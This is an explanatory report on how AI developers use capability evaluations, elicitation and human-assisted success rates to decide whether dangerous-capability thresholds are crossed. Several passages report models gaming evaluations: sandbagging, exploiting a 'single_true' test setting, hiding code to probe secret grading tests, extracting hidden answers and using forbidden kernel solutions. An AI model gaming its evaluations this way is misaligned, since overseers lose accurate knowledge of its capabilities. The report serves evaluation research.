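# Elicitation and Human Assistance in AI Capability Evaluations: How Developers Decide That a Threshold Has Been Crossed

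## What a capability evaluation is for

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators set the model tasks, such as repairing faulty software, answering questions about laboratory work or breaking into a practice network, and count how often it succeeds. Developers run many of these tests only to compare models and track progress. They run others to find out whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and whether they should therefore withhold it, delay it, or limit its training, internal use or release.

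A developer sets out the rules for that more serious purpose in a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released the first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an independent evaluator of AI models, lists twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer should strengthen its safeguards or restrict the model. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research to the point where AI development speeds up.

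Frameworks began as voluntary promises and are now partly required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers. The passages that METR reproduces show that, in both cases, developers still set their own thresholds.

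### Three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest when it updated the policy's web page on 2 December. For each threshold, a table lists the protections Anthropic plans for itself and the more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone, because less careful rivals would then set the pace of development. The first version was stricter and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

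Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, which calls for safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which calls for them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on legal compliance that builds on the framework without replacing it. In August, it announced it would revise the framework for more capable models.

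Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April. Its main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and the April version added a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe. Google also sets alert thresholds, which are test results or expert findings chosen to give warning before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

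### From threat model to decision

All three developers reason in much the same way. They start with a threat model, which describes who or what would cause harm with a model, by which steps and with which resources. Suppose that analysts worry about a small group with basic scientific training that wants to produce a known pathogen. The group can read published papers as well as anyone, but experts tell the analysts that such groups usually fail because they lack hands-on laboratory skill.

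If a lack of bench skill protects the public, the threshold is the level of ability at which a model can make up for that lack. Google's method, in general terms, is to identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then define each critical level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. OpenAI also restricts which dangers get a threshold. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI takes to mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be out of reach with older tools, and evaluators must be able to measure the capability behind it.

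Evaluators can't test the threshold directly, since that would mean making the weapon, so they use stand-ins. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, sorts these by how demanding they are and how much they prove. The least demanding method is to compare a new model's scores on standard tests with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does worse on all of them, the developer may stop there. A more demanding method tests the obstacle itself, in this example by checking whether the model can get beginners through laboratory procedures. The most demanding method simulates a large part of the scenario with harmless materials, with some beginners using the model and others working without it.

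The tests produce success rates, meaning the share of attempts or tasks in which the model meets the test's criterion. Some developers fix a numerical cut-off in advance, but somebody still has to judge what the number means. In its framework, Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic's framework states that the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and it asks for a reasoned argument instead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument about misaligned AI systems. It starts from a threat model, goes through a series of claims about the models' abilities and tendencies, and then reaches an overall assessment of risk.

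A developer can declare that it has crossed its own threshold based on a forecast, even if no current model has passed a test for it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress, is an example. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed an early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it declared in a stock-market filing that the threshold had been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the filing was based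 on what Anthropic expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

The last step is deciding whether to restrict the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The model Astra went through this process in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed Astra under its strictest security rules and kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until they complied with those rules. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, partly because of a recent security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. After more tests, OpenAI announced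 on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, and the news outlet Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the most powerful cyber abilities would be limited to a small group of trusted testers. A developer can therefore still release a model that crosses even the highest threshold in a framework, but crossing it changes the terms on which the developer lets people use the model.

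### Why a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one

A high score is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a low one. If a model repairs a program, it has shown that it can, provided that it did not remember the answer from its training or tamper with the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have refused the request, received a poorly written prompt, lacked a tool it needed or run out of time. The Frontier Model Forum adds the possibility of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

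A success is more conclusive than a failure because a model has a capability if at least one practicable way of running it gets the job done. One success proves that such a way exists, but a failure rules out only the way the evaluators tried. Elicitation is the work of finding better ways, such as better prompts, tools or further training, and the better it is done, the stronger the evidence from a failure that the model lacks the capability.

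Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that an evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has a certain ability and that it does not. If the model has the ability, the test will bring it out 60% of the time. If it does not, it will pass by some fluke 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which tells how far evidence should shift a belief, the probability that the model has the ability becomes

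- after a pass: 0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 97%
- after a failure: 0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 29%.

A pass makes it nearly certain that the model has the ability, while a failure still leaves a more than 25% chance that it does. If the evaluators work harder, so that the test brings out the ability 95% of the time when the model has it, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%. A pass means almost the same as before, so nearly all the benefit of the extra work is that failures become more informative.

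This matters because developers rely on a model's test failures when they decide to proceed without further safeguards. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. To reach that conclusion, a developer needs a rule-out, a finding that the model lacks the capability, strong enough to justify omitting the matching safeguards. Google notes that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, and concludes that the tests should be conservative.

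Anthropic's experience suggests that this worry arises in practice. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its policy change log that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. By February 2026, it wrote in the same log that confidently ruling out the AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

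Passing an evaluation proves only that the model can do the test task. Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on how closely that task matches the threat. A model that answers every question in a biology exam correctly, for example, may still be of little use to a beginner working in a lab.

### Success alone, success together

Evaluators also have to decide whether they are measuring what a person could do with the model's help or what the model could do alone. OpenAI's thresholds cover both, and each requires a different measurement.

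One example task is to repair a faulty program so that it passes a set of checks. An evaluator collects 100 attempts at this task under each of three conditions.

- **The model alone.** It receives the program and the instruction to repair it, and nobody steps in. It succeeds 30 times, an autonomous success rate of 30%.
- **A person alone.** A hundred programmers each try the repair once without the model, and 40 succeed.
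- **The two together.** A hundred other programmers of similar experience each try it once with the model. They give it hints, choose among its suggestions and correct its mistakes. This time 75 succeed, an assisted success rate of 75%.

Two subtractions follow:

- assisted-autonomous gap = together − model alone = 75 − 30 = 45 percentage points
- uplift = together − person alone = 75 − 40 = 35 percentage points.

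The gap measures what the person adds to the model, and uplift measures what the model adds to the person. People confuse the two easily, because both start from the same 75%. Uplift also depends on who the people are, so the programmers who work alone must resemble those who work with the model. Change the people or the model, and the two figures come apart, as in these further invented cases:

| Who works with the model | Model alone | Person alone | Together | Gap | Uplift |
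|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programmers | 30% | 40% | 75% | 45 | 35 |
| Experts | 30% | 74% | 75% | 45 | 1 |
| Beginners | 30% | 5% | 75% | 45 | 70 |
| Beginners with a stronger model | 72% | 5% | 75% | 3 | 70 |

The experts could have done almost everything without the model, so their large gap reflects their own skill. The beginners in the third row have the same gap, but the model takes them from near-certain failure to probable success. If the task were a step towards a weapon, a developer would worry far more about the third row than the second. In the last row, the gap nearly vanishes because the model needs almost no help, while the uplift stays at 70 points. A large gap therefore shows only that the model performs much worse alone than with human help, and such a model can still be dangerous when people use it.

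A developer who has measured a model's success rates on dangerous test tasks faces three questions when deciding whether to restrict it. How should the developer judge from those rates whether the model has crossed a threshold? How hard should evaluators try to elicit the model's full ability before anyone relies on a low score? And if the model succeeds with human help but fails alone, what should the developer conclude, and should that gap affect the decision at all?

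## Turning task success rates into a threshold

Before comparing a success rate with a capability threshold, developers have to decide how to count repeated attempts and how high the score must be. Either decision can change their verdict on the same model.

### Repeated attempts and long chains

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent, so one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The model then fails all of k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

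pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts (p = 5%), its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts (k = 16) is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%.

Long chains of steps lower the success rate. If a job takes ten consecutive steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole job only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If the model notices when a step has failed and can retry it once, its success rate rises to 99% per step and about 90% for the whole job.

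The pass@k formula describes a single task, and it can mislead people who apply it to an average over many tasks. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on testing that model, includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a set of expert-level hacking tasks, and the model solved 52.4% of them at the first attempt. From that average, the formula predicts that it would solve about 98% within five attempts, but AISI measured 71.4%, with a margin of error of about 20 points.

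The likely reason is that models solve some tasks almost every time and others never, so retries help only with the tasks in between. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Evaluators therefore have to run all sixteen attempts to measure what a model can achieve with them.

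Whether one success in many attempts is enough depends on the consequences of failure. Attackers who search for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computers lose little by failing, so they can run the model hundreds of times and keep the one exploit that works. Intruders on a live network need a model that succeeds consistently, because every failed attempt may set off an alarm. Beginners in a laboratory need one too, because a failure can waste weeks of work and they may be unable to tell which of the model's sixteen answers is correct.

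OpenAI has counted both ways. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports pass@1 on this test, measured over three runs, because consistency indicates how much it costs to find a flaw with the model and whether an attacker could evade security systems that look for large numbers of attempts. OpenAI's experts consider the flaws in this test fairly simple, so an occasional success would be weak evidence of capability.

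OpenAI applied a more lenient rule to its cyber range, a set of fifteen simulated networks that it used to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model had sixteen trials on each network and passed if it succeeded in at least one. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 passed fourteen of the fifteen. This rule suits an early-warning test because one complete attack proves that the model can carry it out.

The drawback is that results can flip by chance when a model rarely succeeds. GPT-5.4 failed a firewall scenario that an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had passed, and its overall pass rate fell from 80% to 73%. But a model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass such a scenario only 56% of the time, even with sixteen trials, so the newer model could have been just as capable. A model that succeeds in 17% of its trials would still fail sixteen in a row about one time in twenty, so sixteen failures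 are weaker evidence of inability than they seem.

### Where the lines come from

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, set the threshold for autonomous replication at a 50% success rate over a list of tasks. Autonomous replication means a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. A fixed percentage is easy to check, but whether a model reaches it depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A model that solves every easy task and no hard one scores 50% if the list has five of each, and 80% if it has eight easy tasks and two hard ones.

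OpenAI attaches an indicative threshold to many of its tests, a score it treats as a sign, but not proof, that a model has reached a capability threshold. Some of these indicative thresholds come from the scores of human experts. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, along with three questions about each. Each question described a mistake and the failed experiment that resulted. Twelve other experts answered the questions, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%.

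Comparing the model with experts makes sense if the public is safe partly because beginners lack expert advice, since a model that outperforms 80% of experts might supply it. But with only twelve experts, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-best scores, so one or two stronger recruits could have raised it.

For other tests, OpenAI set the line using a survey of twenty independent experts and the judgement of its own specialists. One test presents five very similar protein designs, and the model has to pick out the one that binds to its target. OpenAI set the line at 30% correct answers. In another test, the model designs DNA sequences that compete with those of Ledidi, a free design program, and the line is a 90% win rate.

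OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added new tests with new lines. The table shows some of the lines from these two cards, with the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, the July flagship, and Astra, which followed in September. In the last two rows, a score of 1 means a perfect prediction.

| Test | Line | Basis for the line | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.5% | 55.8% |
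| Published lab procedures | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 experts | 43.5% | 41.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| Protein binding | 30% | Survey of 20 experts, own specialists | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| DNA design | 90% | Survey of 20 experts, own specialists | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| Assembly of virus shells | 0.60 | Advice from internal and external experts | 0.529 | 0.528 |
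| Effects of changes to the protein SHP2 | 0.60 | Internal discussion, survey of 14 experts | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The first three tests in the table and a fourth, on tacit laboratory knowledge, concern OpenAI's High threshold in biology, which is about help for beginners. The others concern the Critical threshold. The GPT-5.6 models scored above the line on three of the four High tests and on none of the three Critical tests that OpenAI used in July. OpenAI concluded that it should treat the models as High, as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies might later change this conclusion.

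Lines that come from expert opinion can move easily. In April, OpenAI had put the protein line at 50% and the DNA line at 80%. By July, it had lowered the first to 30% and raised the second to 90%. OpenAI argued for a demanding protein line on the grounds that errors compound over the steps of a biology project, so one unreliable step can make the whole project fail. That argument by itself favours a high line, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's pass@4 scoring, which gives a model credit if any one of four attempts is right, although a laboratory might have to pay for all four. None of this changed a verdict, because the models were far below both the old lines and the new ones. It would matter for a model that scored 40% on the protein test, which is below the old line but above the new one. OpenAI describes setting a line for the SHP2 test as "difficult" and calls its choice preliminary.

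### Time horizons and early warning

A time horizon expresses a model's success rates as a task length. METR first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks.

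One simple curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls. Take a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, and let b be 1. Its 80% horizon is then 30 minutes, and its 99% horizon is a little over one minute. The choice of reliability level can therefore make the same model look capable of an afternoon's work or of almost nothing.

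METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. This is a problem for threat models in which an attacker can't make mistakes, because that attacker may need a level of reliability that nobody has measured.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that the model works for two hours on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares models with people who are new to a project. Its tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work. A horizon therefore can't serve as a threshold until somebody argues that software tasks of a certain length correspond to a certain danger.

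The estimates can also be very uncertain. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's data contained only fourteen tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. The post also cites a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a policy had set its threshold at eight hours, this result could not have shown whether the model had crossed it.

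Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the level at which models become dangerous. How far below should depend on how fast models improve, because an alert is useful only if it leaves time to prepare safeguards. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

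To illustrate the effect of the revision, suppose a developer considers ten-hour tasks dangerous and needs six months to prepare. If horizons double every eight months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 in six months, so the developer should set its alert at about six hours. If they double every 4.7 months, they grow by a factor of 2.4, and the alert should be set at about four hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, so even the four-hour alert might have come too late.

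### Ten runs through a simulated network

AISI's best-known cyber test is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. To get there, it must find weak points, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Runs are expensive because each can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI usually reports ten runs per model.

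Three different results have been published for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported in April that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave AISI's result as two in ten, compared with three in ten for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI also used the two-in-ten figure in July. Between April and July, AISI reported three in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol reached seven in ten.

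The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the exact method for small samples. Each interval is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result.

| Model | Successes in 10 runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first figure | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, second figure | 2 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, third figure | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 | 7% to 65% |
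| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 35% to 93% |

GPT-5.5's three figures may differ because they come from different versions of the model or different runs, but chance alone could also explain the differences. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed in one, two or three of ten runs about 77% of the time. For the same reason, the difference between two and three successes cannot show that Mythos Preview was the better attacker, or that the two models were nearly equal.

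Even the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain. Whether it is statistically significant depends on which of the three published results for GPT-5.5 one uses. If the two models were equally good, a gap as large as the one between two and seven successes would appear about 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% cutoff for significance. The probability is 2% if GPT-5.5 had one success and 18% if it had three. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, with 95% against 85%, which makes a real improvement more plausible, though the margins of error overlap there too.

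A small change in skill can also produce a large change in the final score. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, raising a model's success rate on the whole attack from 10% to 70% would only require raising its success rate on each step from 93% to 99%. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry them, but the calculation shows why scores on long tasks can rise sharply from one model to the next.

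Some conclusions depend little on the exact success rate. After GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts, AISI judged that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own. After GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in seven of ten, AISI judged that it could do so if it already had access and someone had directed it to attack. A developer whose policy set the threshold at a 50% success rate would find it harder to decide whether a model had crossed it, because both six and seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate well below 50%.

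More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. An evaluator needs about a hundred runs to narrow it to ten points either way, which at AISI's upper limit means ten billion tokens. AISI has published a tool called optstop to make better use of the money. AISI says it keeps running a test where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is already precise. Evaluators can also give credit for partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores each run by how far it gets, so failed runs still provide information. But a model can reach many milestones without finishing an attack. On another AISI range, GPT-5.6 Sol got to step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts and never completed the range.

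Extra runs also can't make up for a shortage of different tasks. Only six tasks in AISI's set of shorter hacking exercises take an expert eight hours or more. Repeating those six would measure a model's success rate on them more precisely, but AISI still wouldn't know how the model would do on other tasks of similar length.

### False successes

All these calculations assume that a recorded success is a real one. OpenAI found a reason to doubt this in its protein-binding test. Each problem has exactly one correct design among five, which OpenAI did not tell the models so that they could not simply guess. The test records showed that some interim versions of its models had worked out the number from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single_true".

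A hint like that can greatly inflate a model's score. When one of five answers is known to be right, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time. With four independent guesses, the chance that at least one is right rises to 59%, almost twice the 30% line, even without any knowledge of biology. The hint does not seem to have affected the published results, since Astra scored zero, but OpenAI retired the test.

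In another case, the help came from the model's training rather than from the test itself. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different, publicly known one, built an attack on that and received full credit. Astra scored 100% on the whole test, and OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the result.

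OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Memorization had made the first score unreliable, but the second result still supported the conclusion that Astra was far more capable.

Flaws in the grader can also make a score hard to interpret. In OpenAI's DNA test, another AI model predicts how well each sequence would bind, and nobody makes the sequence in a laboratory. As models improve, a rising score could mean that they have become better at biology or that they have learned to imitate the grader's mistakes. OpenAI retired this test too, and said it preferred tests with real laboratory data.

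The largest distortion comes from cheating, in which a model exploits bugs in the test or uses forbidden methods instead of doing the task. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

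| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of scoring the cheating runs assumes something about what the model would have done honestly. Counting a run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, although it may just have taken a shortcut, while counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Leaving the runs out left METR without any data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours anyway.

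METR concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This is a reasonable inference, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which is what a test should catch. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, and METR states that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

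Refusals raise the same problem in the opposite direction, since a model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it correctly. On OpenAI's sixty-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, where the line is 80%, Astra scored 63.3%. OpenAI also calculates the score with every refusal counted as a success, which gave 90%. The two figures correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, so leaving the refusals out would give 86%. Astra was therefore below the line if refusals counted as failures, and above it if they were left out or counted as successes. Counting them as successes is sensible for a safety decision, because people who get past a model's refusals will have access to any answer it can give.

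### Saturated tests and the retreat from fixed scores

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Tests saturate quickly. OpenAI assembled 63 hacking challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex mostly failed, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them. By September, OpenAI had retired both this set and CVE-Bench, the two tests it had used for the High threshold in cybersecurity.

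A saturated test can show that a model is above a threshold but not how far above, so it can't rule out that the model has also crossed the next one. It can also hide differences between models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, which made it hard to see that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. The gap became visible only with newer, harder tests.

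Scores may also stop rising well below 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% on TroubleshootingBench, slightly below GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suspects that the test is saturated and the difference is noise. If so, something other than ability, such as ambiguous questions, may be limiting the score. Developers can replace a saturated test, but each new test needs a new cutoff score, and its results can't be compared directly with the old ones.

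In version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but it often could not tell whether they had crossed them. In those cases, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but that is hard to do when a developer is unsure of its own result.

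Anthropic's main example was biology, where its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But these tests were too unlike real weapons work to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

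Version 3.0 therefore introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In these reports, such as the August one, a test score is one piece of evidence in a longer argument, alongside the safeguards already in place.

There is a good case for this. Scores on biology questions, for instance, matter less if strong safeguards already block dangerous answers, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for that. GovAI also reports Anthropic's view that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

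GovAI's reaction was negative at first but became more favourable. It values the openness of the Risk Reports, especially about models that Anthropic uses only internally, and it thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises the company would not keep. Its main worry about the new method is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports, which amounts to "grading its own homework". GovAI also notes that the new version dropped a threshold for AI research, which a model would have reached once it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

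The objection about self-grading is serious, because a long argument that draws on confidential evidence is much harder for an outsider to check than a published score against a published cutoff. But fixed cutoffs protect the public less than they appear to if the developer can change them, as OpenAI did for two of its biology tests within three months. A developer could keep some of the benefit of both methods by publishing its cutoffs before testing and explaining any decision that departs from them. Anthropic's new policy instead relies on outside reviewers, but it requires them only in special cases, such as when a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions. In February, Anthropic said none of its models required such a review yet, though it was already running trials of the process.

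## What elicitation adds to a measured score

Evaluators always measure a model with a particular prompt, set of tools and computing budget, and the same model can score above or below a cutoff depending on how well they chose these. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score they measured and the score the model could have reached if they had worked more on this setup. Nobody knows the size of the gap in advance, but evaluators can get some idea of it by adding one elicitation method at a time and seeing how far the score rises.

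How much an elicitation method helps depends on why the model was failing. In guidelines from 2024, METR suggested sorting failures by how easily evaluators could fix them. Some failures have little to do with ability, such as when the test software cuts off the instructions, the model refuses, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR calls these failures spurious and advises evaluators to fix them even in the final test. Others, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious remedy, and METR advises evaluators to count them if they have made an honest attempt to fix them on practice tasks. Some failures fall between these two groups because fixing them involves a trade-off. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to work faster could make it do worse on other tasks. METR described these categories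 as informed guesses and had not tested whether failures divide up this way.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites early research which found that elicitation methods could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. That estimate predates today's models, which gain more from some methods and less from others than older models did, so recent measurements of individual methods are a better guide.

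### Prompts

Evaluators usually start with the prompt, because changing it takes almost no effort. They can tell the model to plan before it acts, break the task into parts, or show it a few solved examples. This helps when the model has misunderstood the task, used the wrong format, or left part of the work for a person to do.

A single instruction can greatly lower a score. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Improvements are harder to predict. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, on several models. Different models responded to different prompts, and even apparently random text raised some scores. An evaluator who has tried only one or two prompts can therefore say little about how others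 would affect the score.

### Tools and scaffolds

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. It helps when a model fails because it lacks the means to do a task, such as a way to run the program it is writing. It can also stop a model from losing track of a long job. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the scaffold can have the model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary.

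Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a better scaffold can raise a score. In one test, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a computer chip. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need about 8 hours to make it 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model's best speedup was 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just below the 8-hour level, and 427-fold with an experimental one, above the 40-hour level.

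The average result with the standard scaffold already exceeded the test's official cutoff of a 100-fold speedup, but the better scaffold changed how Anthropic interpreted the result. The company concluded that its tools, rather than the model's own limits, had been holding back some of the model's ability. It also concluded that it could no longer cleanly rule out that the model had crossed its AI research threshold. It still judged that the model had not crossed it, mainly because none of the sixteen staff members it surveyed believed, after follow-up questions, that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolding.

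The kernel figures need some caution because they come from a single task and both are the best of several runs, so luck contributed to them. Anthropic also found that the model had used explicitly forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test. A better scaffold can help a model find shortcuts as well as real improvements, so somebody has to read the records to tell which it found.

### Repeated attempts and selection

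Repeated attempts help when a model can do a task but sometimes starts badly or makes a careless mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 93% of its attempts at a set of public hacking challenges, and solved every challenge at least once in thirty attempts.

Extra attempts help in practice only if someone can pick out the right one, which beginners in a laboratory may be unable to do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI study that also scored partial progress on The Last Ones, measured how much this matters by letting six models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. In half of the runs, the software confirmed only that it had saved each answer, while in the other half it reported whether the answer was correct.

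On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, resubmitting answers added 9.3 percentage points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, resubmitting added 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 with it. Feedback probably helped less on SWE-Bench Pro because the models could check much of their work themselves by running code.

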